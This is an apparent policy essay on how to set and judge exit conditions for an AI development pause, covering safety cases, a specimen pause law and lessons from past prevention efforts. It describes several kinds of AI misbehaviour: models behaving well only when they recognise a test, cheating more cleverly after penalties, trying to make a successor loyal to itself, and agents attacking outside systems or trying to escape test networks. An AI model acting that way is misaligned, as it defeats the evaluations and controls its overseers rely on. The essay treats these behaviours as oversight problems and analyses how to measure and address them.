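A simple calculation shows how much evidence they lose. Suppose that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, but otherwise behaves as it would in real use. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, then

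failure rate in tests = (1 − *r*) × failure rate in use.

The table applies this to a model that breaks a serious rule in 2% of real tasks. The last column covers a different case, where evaluators run 3,000 tests and see no failures.

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in tests, if the true rate is 2% | Highest true rate consistent with 3,000 clean tests, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
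| 0% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.02% | About 10% |

At Astra's level of recognition, the tests would miss half of the failures, but evaluators could correct for this if they knew the share. The greater danger is that recognition changes during the pause. If a model recognised 50% of tests as tests at the start and its successor recognised 90%, the measured failure rate would fall from 1% to 0.2% even if the successor behaved no better in use. Officials might end the pause because of this apparent 80% improvement.

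Training could produce the same illusion. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI testing body, lectured on AI risk in late 2026. According to the introduction to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, models that developers penalise for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. If a company detects half as much cheating after such training, its model may have become more honest or harder to catch.

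An agreement can still use tests, but it should give bad results more weight than good ones. If a model attacks an outside system during a test, the failure counts, since it shows that the model can do this and, in at least some conditions, will. Good behaviour should count for much less unless evaluators can show that the model didn't detect the test. They could also sample the model's real work, where it is less likely to detect a test, but sampling works only for failures that people can survive.

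Evaluators can rely more on safeguards that do not depend on the model's good intentions. To test a locked-down network, they can tell the model to escape and encourage it as strongly as they can. The test then works even if the model recognizes that it is being tested, unless it deliberately holds back. The extra training suggested by AI Futures Project might reveal whether it is doing so.

Each safety report should estimate how often the model recognised that it was being tested. Companies could artificially lower this figure by training a model to stop mentioning that it might be in a test, so evaluators would need evidence from inside the model as well as from its writing. Evaluators must also be allowed to answer, as Astra's testers did, that they cannot tell whether the model is safe. An agreement should state in advance whether a company may proceed after that answer.

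### The exit conditions on offer

An exit condition is a criterion, written down before the pause begins, for ending, extending or tightening it. Several people and organisations have proposed conditions for ending a restriction, but most would be hard to apply as written.

| Proposal | The restriction ends when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it | Not stated |
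| AI Futures Project's *Plan A* | Industry has built the means to develop AI safely | Mainly the United States and China |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Development can continue without the risk of extinction, perhaps after decades | Leaders of the member countries |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | A company's safeguards have improved in line with its model's capabilities | Regulators |
| OpenAI's proposal | Developers prove that their safeguards are sufficient for the next threshold | Companies, using standards they agree among themselves |

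The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence until two conditions hold. One is scientific consensus, but scientists have no procedure for declaring it, and the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament were far from agreement. Drafters could make this condition usable by naming a panel in advance and requiring, say, four-fifths of its members to agree, but whoever chose the panel would then have a lot of influence over the answer.

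Public support is easier to measure. Rodriguez says two thirds of Americans, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast, so the condition does not look close to met. Voters can reasonably decide how much risk to accept, even though they can't judge whether a safeguard works. A vote in an elected legislature would be harder to manipulate than an opinion poll, because pollsters can change the result by rewording the question.

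*Plan A* has a more practical purpose. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes its pause as a chance for the industry to "build some scaffolding around safe development". AI Futures Project expects that an international agreement would give officials enough time to try out and improve difficult methods, such as formal risk assessments, but that an American pause of at most a year would not. Lifland, of the same group, has the stricter overall goal of preventing existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely. He would also let the United States resume development if talks with China failed, so for him the end of the pause depends on diplomacy as well as science.

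Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would not accept a 10% chance of extinction, but this does not settle whether leaders should resume development at 1% or 0.1%. Without a number or an agreed test, leaders could always ask for more certainty if they wanted to continue the halt, or claim to have enough if they wanted to end it.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) explains that Amodei's version ties the pace of development to progress in protection, so it doesn't need an end date. A company whose safeguards kept up would never have to stop. But it is hard to decide what counts as keeping up. If a model's cyber ability doubles, the agreement might require that attackers succeed half as often, a tenth as often, or not at all. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for blocking models, so that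 officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable with today's methods of assessing risk, but he still wants the government to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust the companies.

Companies have even more freedom under their own voluntary rules. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic itself decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start the delayed training run. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. This is a realistic response to competition, but it lets the least careful company lower the standard for the others.

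An agreement between companies or countries will probably need a rule about rivals too. AI Futures Project would set the American limit on risk partly according to what China did, tightening it if China adopted similar rules and relaxing it if China accelerated. An explicit rule like this is better than an unwritten understanding, because everyone can see which Chinese actions would end the American restriction.

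Christiano's condition is more modest and would suit a first pause. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most. Officials could test part of this with a drill in which they order every frontier company to stop a training run within two days, then see whether auditors can confirm that all of them did. A successful drill would show that a government could stop the next attempt to build superintelligence, though not that anyone could build it safely.

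### The dispute over safety cases

Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's proposal both require someone to judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough. The usual tool is a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is backed by evidence and open to outside review. An AI company might argue that a model cannot escape from its data centre because three independent barriers would each stop it, and provide test results for each one. Reviewers would look for a flaw, such as a single password that opens all three.

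In August 2026, AI Futures Project described a limit on assessed risk as its best guess at the ideal system. It argued that speed is only a rough stand-in for danger. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make the next model loyal to itself instead of to people. Slowing down probably helps, but the company should also withdraw the model until it has a remedy. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on risk gives the company a particular reason to do so. It also rewards companies for paying for extra monitoring or agreeing to use a safer algorithm that is ten times less efficient.

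The group added that companies might need contingency plans to meet even a loose limit. Each company would have to say what it would do if a training run produced a more capable model than it expected, or if it caught a model trying to gain unmonitored access to the data centre. An assessor would also have to believe that managers would follow the plan when it became expensive.

By the end of November, AI Futures Project was arguing that it was too early to use this method. It published *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, and Lifland links to the post to explain why he prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research. According to Common Dreams, his colleagues Westover and Sheffield mainly argue that scientists and regulators do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. The two fear safety-washing for this reason.

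An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the reviewers' skill. Suppose 30% of the models that companies submit are unsafe. If reviewers reject 80% of the unsafe models and 20% of the safe ones, about 10% of the models they approve will be unsafe. If they can't tell the difference and reject half of each, 30% of the approved models will be unsafe, and the review will have reassured people without lowering that share. To get the share down to 1% while still rejecting 20% of the safe models, reviewers would have to catch about 98% of the unsafe ones.

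Nobody knows how well today's assessors would do. AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing report on frontier risks gives no numerical estimates, so it could not be used to enforce a limit. The group had also warned in an August post that companies would press assessors to call their models safe. Assessors who looked only at near-term risk might also give companies little reason to do long-term alignment research or to prevent rivals from copying their models. A badly run system could displace rules that are harder to game.

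These are strong reasons not to base the pace on safety cases today, and test recognition makes them stronger. But a limit on computing power doesn't show when it should end. A government that starts with one will eventually have to judge whether a more capable model would be safe, and it will do this better if assessors have practised. The two methods therefore work fairly well together. Regulators can limit computing power to control speed during the pause, while companies write safety cases that aren't yet used to make decisions and assessors try to find flaws in them.

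The dispute is also about who must prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Charlie Bullock, of the policy organisation LawAI, told readers to judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He noted that the only federal bill it had supported was an industry draft from October. Common Dreams reports that this draft would have stopped the government from blocking dangerous models except when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. Regulators would have had to prove the danger, which is nearly impossible to do in advance. A safety case instead requires the developer to provide the evidence, which is the best reason to keep safety cases even if assessors are not ready to rely on them.

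### A specimen specification

The table gives an example of an American law that would impose a short pause. Its numbers are illustrative, and legislators would have to set their own after measuring the starting position.

| Item | Specimen text |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Auditors are confident that a company is improving its models more than twice as fast as a year before; or agents at any frontier company again attack outside systems without permission |
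| Scope | All American companies with a model less than six months behind the best. No training or research to raise capabilities, with small improvements added together from the first day. Existing models stay on sale, and companies use the freed computing power for published safety research |
| Length | Six months, with a public review after three. Congress may extend it once, by up to six months |
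| Deliverables | An inquiry into the causes of one 2026 incident (month 2); a repeat of the July test at three companies (month 3); a trial of existing safeguards, unchanged, on the newest existing models (month 4); an outside attempt to steal model weights (month 5); a regulator with staff and published capability thresholds (month 6) |
| Measure: compliance | Cyber ability rises by less than 10%, when the trend implies about 130% |
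| Measure: outputs | Outside teams publish at least four of the five deliverables on time, including the repeat of the July test |
| Measure: safety results | Attackers with the same budget succeed half as often as on the first day; rule-breaking in monitored real use falls by half for each class of model |
| Measure: readiness | At least two of three assessors accept a safety case for the next training run. "Cannot tell" counts as a refusal |
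| Assessor | Three organisations that the regulator chooses and pays. They have roughly an employee's access, and they publish their disagreements |
| Default on expiry | The pause becomes a limit of 5% of computing power for raising capabilities. The limit rises by five points every two months and ends after a year, unless Congress renews it |
| Findings that would shorten it | The measures for safety results and readiness are met early; the best Chinese model comes within three months of the best American one; safeguards show no improvement at the three-month review |
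| Findings that would extend it | Safeguards are improving but have not reached the target; models recognise tests more often than at the start; China agrees to a matching pause |
| Findings that it was unnecessary | Safeguards already withstand attack on the first day; agents stop trying to break out once companies fix ordinary containment faults; auditors find that AI research had not accelerated much |
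| Findings that it failed | Capabilities rise at more than half the usual speed; attackers succeed as often at the end as at the start; companies move the work to undeclared computers; a company can no longer shut down its own models |

The default on expiry is probably the most important of these entries. If the law said that training could resume only after assessors accepted a safety case, a pause could last indefinitely because nobody knew how to write a good one. If everything resumed on a fixed date, companies could do very little and wait. The specimen lets the pause expire but replaces it with a limit that rises gradually. This resembles the adjustable brakes recommended by the blogger felipecalerof, who also warns that pausing and resuming before the critical period may add no time to that period, or even shorten it. Officials could still tighten a gradual limit if the critical period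 came later than they expected.

Under the specimen, training could resume when the pause expired even if assessors had rejected a safety case, though the rejection would give Congress a reason to extend the pause or keep the limit low. Supporters of a much stricter rule will object that a company could then continue without showing that its next model is safe. That is a real danger, but an American law that stayed in force until developers could show that their models were safe might outlast the country's lead over China. A worldwide agreement could have a stricter default.

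If researchers haven't improved any safeguards after three months, Congress should change how companies use the time, or end the pause and put its effort into an international halt. A pause that produces no safety knowledge can raise the risk, so more months of the same would probably not help. Slow but measurable improvement is a much better reason to extend the pause.

Findings that would count against the pause should be specified as precisely as those that would support it. Once companies have repaired their containment, the July test can be repeated. If no agent tries to break out, and evaluators have good evidence that the agents do not recognise the test, supporters lose one of their main reasons for the pause. If agents at all three companies still try, sceptics should give up the claim that a better network would have solved the problem.

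Both sides could write down their predictions before the test. Suppose supporters of the pause gave an 80% chance that the agents would try again and opponents gave 20%. If the agents did try again, an observer with no prior preference would go from 50% to 80% confidence in the supporters' view. If they didn't, the observer's confidence would fall to 20%. Either way, the observer would learn far more than anyone could from a single quiet period.

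Congress would also have to pay for the first-day tests before the trigger was met, because assessors cannot reconstruct the starting position afterwards. They need to know how often attackers succeed, how often models recognise tests and when companies had planned to begin training. If they collect this information only after the pause starts, companies will already have had a reason to change it.

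## How other avoided disasters were judged afterwards

Four earlier attempts to prevent a disaster now have very different reputations. Almost everyone credits the treaty that protected the ozone layer. People still argue about the computer repairs before the year 2000, the decision by biologists to halt some genetic experiments in 1974, and the pause in American funding for research on dangerous viruses.

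| Case | What people feared | What they did | Basis for the counterfactual | Do people agree now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer, from 1987 | Loss of protection against ultraviolet radiation | Phased out the gases responsible | A physical model that scientists had tested | Yes |
| Year-2000 computer bug | Failures spreading through the economy | Checked and repaired computers | Countries and firms that did little | No |
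| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Dangerous new germs escaping from laboratories | Halted some experiments, then required precautions | Experience under looser rules | Largely about the danger, less about the halt |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | A pandemic starting in a laboratory | Stopped funding selected projects | Almost nothing | No |

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. In 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out CFCs and similar gases.

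Twenty-two years later, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, simulated the "world avoided", in which nobody regulates the gases and their production grows by 3% a year. That world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses last all year instead of one season. By 2060, the radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

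In a simulation of a world that never regulated CFCs, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere holds steady until about 2053, then collapses almost to zero by 2058. Anyone in that world who judged the danger by this measure alone would have been reassured for decades, until the collapse.

People trust this account of a world that never existed because scientists could test the mechanism behind it. Laboratory measurements, observations of the atmosphere and modelling had all confirmed that the gases destroy ozone. The reactions that cause the simulated tropical collapse also happen in the Antarctic ozone hole, so Newman and colleagues were extending a process that scientists had already observed.

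Long before the ozone layer recovered, scientists could also check whether the treaty was working. According to Live Science's *Climate Success Story*, Newman told a scientific meeting that the gases were declining as expected and that the treaty had caused the decline. NASA Earth Observatory quotes his colleague Richard Stolarski as saying that he hadn't expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

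The simulation's weakest part is its assumption about industrial growth. At 3% annual growth, companies would produce ten times as much of the gases in 2065 as in 1987, but at 1% they would produce only about twice as much. Nobody can know which would have happened, or whether companies would have switched to substitutes anyway. An AI agreement raises the same uncertainty, but ozone researchers can rerun their model with a different growth rate and see how the result changes. AI researchers have no comparable model for estimating how the industry's growth rate affects the probability of catastrophe.

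### The year-2000 computer problem

Early programmers saved storage space by recording years with two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. By the late 1990s many people feared that payrolls, lifts and air navigation would fail on the same night. The Conversation puts the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion. *The Y2K scare*, by the economist John Quiggin (2005), puts it at up to $500 billion, including 12 billion Australian dollars in Australia, though he suspects the Australian estimate is too high.

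Quiggin argues that companies and governments wasted most of the money they spent preparing for the millennium bug. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and left the rest until something broke, which he calls "fix on failure". His main evidence is a comparison with places that prepared little. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Eastern Europe and poorer countries ignored it almost entirely. In November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. None of these places suffered serious failures, and neither did the many small businesses and schools that had done nothing.

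Quiggin also thinks people could have known this months earlier. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of the failures would occur during 1999, as computers began handling dates in the following year. That implied nearly twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failing in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

His inference is good but not conclusive. When three failures are expected, there is still a one-in-twenty chance of seeing none. The 1999 record was therefore compatible with an expected five or six critical failures in 2000, which is still very far from economic collapse. However, engineers had already repaired many critical systems by then. The quiet year was a reason to cancel further work in mid-1999, but it was much weaker evidence about whether the earlier repairs had been necessary.

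Defenders of the spending answered the comparison with Italy in several ways. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) said that large companies in Italy and Spain had prepared, though their governments publicised it less. Countries that started early also helped the latecomers, who could then spend less. Smaller organisations had simpler problems and could write invoices by hand while they fixed a computer. The US government's coordinating council added that small firms rarely report faults they repair quickly. In surveys before the new year, more than 70% of companies said they had already had a date-related fault, and the public had heard about almost none of them.

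Quiggin replies that the council was describing fix on failure, and that this approach had worked. He rejects the suggestion that less advanced countries were less exposed. Italy had plenty of computers, he says, and countries with older systems should have had the worst trouble. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and borrow other countries' solutions if latecomers could do so. This last reply is weaker, since somebody had to find the solutions first.

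The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some minor problems, and he would have repaired the most important systems anyway. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions a more serious fault that disabled an American spy satellite for a few days. The comparison with Italy is good evidence that the last and broadest part of the spending achieved little. It cannot show what would have happened if banks and power companies had repaired nothing, because no advanced country tried that.

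Nobody made a serious attempt to settle the question afterwards. Australia published a 17-page report that did not compare costs with benefits, and the American council's final report ran to about 30 pages. Quiggin explains this by incentives. People who argued for spending less risked being blamed for a failure, and in the United States being sued, while those who argued for spending more could always attribute a quiet new year to the repairs. Once the danger had passed, the people who had approved the money had no reason to ask whether they had wasted it.

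Quiggin had published his doubts in 1999, so his verdict isn't hindsight, but he was also defending his own forecast. He recommends giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate" when considering new saints. The same job would be useful in a review of an AI pause, where the appointee could ask each year which parts of the restriction a government could drop without losing any safety.

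### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine genes from bacteria with those of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and the experiment might put the virus's genes into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack called it a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

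In 1974 Berg and several colleagues asked researchers worldwide to stop the experiments that seemed most dangerous. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, these were experiments that used animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more poisonous or more resistant to drugs. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether and how to resume. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they agreed, though not unanimously, to continue under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, issued guidelines in mid-1976.

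NIH loosened the rules over the following years. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) attributes this to laboratories gaining experience and to dangers that "failed to materialize". Supporters of the halt can call this a success, because scientists took precautions, learned that the work was safe and then relaxed the precautions, while critics can call it proof of a false alarm.

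Loosening the rules provided some evidence on who is right. If strict precautions had been preventing accidents, accidents should have become more common as laboratories dropped those precautions. They did not, so most of these experiments were probably much less dangerous than Berg's group had feared. This is better evidence than a quiet period under constant rules.

But the halt could still have been a good decision. In 1974 nobody knew how modified bacteria would behave, and the restrictions probably set research back by two or three years at most. A person who buys fire insurance hasn't made a mistake if the house doesn't burn down. Reviewers should therefore separate two questions that many arguments about Asilomar mix, whether the danger was real and whether the decision was sensible given what people knew at the time.

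The halt also led to political trouble for scientists. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban on the research, which would have applied to Harvard and MIT. Members of Congress drafted bills, and opponents asked courts to stop the experiments. Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, writes that recriminations lasted about five years and that scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves. The 1976 guidelines also had no clear procedure for revising them, which made them slower to loosen even as the evidence of safety grew. An AI agreement could avoid that problem by specifying in advance who may loosen each rule and what evidence they need.

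People often cite Asilomar as a model for AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares it with Amodei's proposal but warns that commercial rivals, unlike scientific ones, rarely hold back. It gives the example of Boeing, which it says hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. No biologist in 1975 stood to lose hundreds of billions of dollars by waiting, but commercial interests were already present. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic DNA methods in November 1974, during the halt, and one of the inventors helped found Genentech in 1976.

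A more important difference is that biologists could loosen their rules gradually and expect to survive a mistake. They also kept working with the same laboratory strains, so ten safe years with a strain were good evidence that the eleventh would be safe. Regulators can loosen AI rules gradually too, but safe experience with one model is weaker evidence that the next will be safe.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

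Gain-of-function research gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can study how a dangerous strain might arise. But a modified virus could escape and start a pandemic. In October 2014, after several safety incidents at American laboratories, the US government paused funding for some of these experiments on influenza and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the pause affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions.

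The government wanted time for a broad review of the risks and benefits, and NIH said that the pause would last until the review had led to a new policy. The pause could therefore end once a policy was adopted, whether or not safety had improved. ASPR, the federal agency for health emergencies, describes the results in its *History of Research Oversight Policies*. An expert advisory board held public meetings and made recommendations, which the White House turned into guidance in January 2017. Later that year the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a procedure for reviewing the riskiest proposals before funding them, and the pause ended.

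The pause succeeded in producing the promised policy, although this took more than three years, compared with about sixteen months from Asilomar to the NIH guidelines. It is much harder to say whether the pause made anyone safer.

Nobody could judge the pause by the number of pandemics that followed. If each of the 11 projects that remained paused would otherwise have had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of starting a pandemic, the chance of at least one over three years would have been about 3%. The other 97% of the time, the projects would have started none even without the pause. Covid-19 appeared about two years after the pause ended, but it did not settle the argument over the pause, because people still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory.

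Critics mainly object that the government never settled which experiments the rules covered. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that campaigns on this issue, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that an informal group of NIH scientists advised on which proposals the pause applied to. NIH decided that certain experiments with hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan did not meet its definition, but some of the hybrids later made specially bred mice sicker. Others dispute U.S. Right to Know's reading of the definition. Reason (2025) reports the broader complaint that neither the pause nor the policies after it restricted the most dangerous work. In 2024, seven years after the pause was supposed to have settled the question, the Biden administration issued another framework, partly to clarify which experiments needed the special review.

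The new procedure has also rarely been used. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists only four projects, and two of those were already under way when they became subject to the pause. This could mean that very few researchers propose dangerous experiments, or that the definition excludes most such experiments from review. The number of reviews doesn't show which is true, but an independent panel could find out by reading a random sample of the proposals that officials did not send for review.

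Carrie Wolinetz (2024), a former NIH official, defended the system before a Senate committee. She pointed out that the government had repeatedly re-examined and revised its oversight for more than twenty years, with help from outside advisers and the public. This is an answer to the charge that officials ignored the problem, but a government can revise a policy many times without finding out whether any version of it reduces accidents.

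An AI agreement could easily repeat this history. If it paused "dangerous capabilities research" and let each company decide what that meant, the companies could exempt much of their work and still comply. Drafters should test the definition before the pause begins by asking several independent reviewers which of the same twenty real projects it covers and checking whether their answers match.

### Votes for prevention

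Even when researchers can measure the benefit of prevention, voters may not reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal spending on storms, floods and other natural disasters with votes in more than 3,000 US counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself in other years and accounted for national swings, to avoid mistaking a county's usual politics or a president's popularity for an effect of spending.

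Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending, but spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote. If relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. On average, each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

Yet preparedness spending saved much more than it cost. A 1% rise in this spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by about 0.105%. An extra $6.7 million therefore prevented $49.4 million of damage, or $7.37 for every dollar spent. Flood defences keep working after one term, so Healy and Malhotra put the full value at about $15 per dollar, after allowing for interest and wear. These are averages, and further spending would probably prevent less damage per dollar if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects. Even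 so, the government spent about sixteen times as much on relief as on preparedness over the period.

Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters ignored preparedness projects. This held even when one president started and finished a project, so the reason was probably not that a successor got the credit. Bigger projects won no more support than small ones. Voters did reward relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris. The researchers could not measure news coverage, which might explain part of the difference.

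Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, doubt that voters are so short-sighted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and only 20% wanted the reverse. Support for prevention persisted when respondents were given arguments for the other side, and they preferred imaginary governors who had spent more on prevention. Real ballot measures on disaster prevention also passed as often as other measures.

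The two studies can both be right. People may want prevention but seldom hear that a politician has paid for it, whereas relief follows an event already in the news. Project Impact, a programme run by the federal disaster agency, gives this explanation some support. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democratic vote was 1.9% higher in the participating counties than elsewhere, although other differences between the counties may explain this. The Bush administration cancelled Project Impact in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle whose damage the programme had reportedly helped to limit.

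Public attention also fades quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there called hurricane protection the top concern. Legislators who vote for an AI pause after a frightening incident should expect attention to fade in the same way. If they leave funding for a later review to a future budget, it may never arrive, so the law that starts the pause should also fund the review.

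### What an AI agreement could borrow

The verdict on the ozone treaty depended on a tested model that connected the treaty with the danger. Researchers could build and test the first parts of such a model for AI by measuring how a cut in computing power changes the growth of capabilities, and how capabilities and safeguards together change the rate of serious incidents. They cannot test the last part, which is how often an incident grows into a catastrophe. Ozone researchers could study the Antarctic hole, a severe example of the damage they feared that left the rest of the world intact. The nearest equivalent for AI is the attack on Hugging Face, but researchers can learn much less from it about the larger danger.

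Comparison groups are possible for parts of an agreement but not for a pause as a whole. Suppose that six companies have to admit embedded evaluators, three in January and three in July, with the order drawn by lot. In the first half of the year, serious incidents fall from 12 to 5 in the January group and from 12 to 10 in the July group. The July group's fall of 2 suggests how much would have changed without evaluators, so their estimated effect is 7 − 2 = 5 fewer incidents. A difference this size could easily arise by chance with so few incidents, so reviewers would need to count more common events, such as failed attempts to leave a test network. Evaluators might also discover incidents that companies would have missed, which would make them look less useful than they are.

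Nobody could stagger a full pause this way without giving the companies that paused later a lead of several months. Countries outside the agreement would also make a poor comparison, because they would have different models and report fewer of their failures. As with the year-2000 repairs, reviewers could probably find out whether particular precautions were worth having, but not what would have happened without any precautions.

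An AI agreement can have dated deliverables, as the specimen law does, but they need to be chosen well. The gain-of-function pause shows that officials can deliver a policy on time without settling what it covers. The specimen law requires the regulator to publish capability thresholds by the sixth month, and a regulator could meet that deadline with thresholds so high that no company would reach them for years. Before accepting the thresholds, reviewers should ask which models of the past two years they would have stopped, and whether independent experts think those were the right ones.
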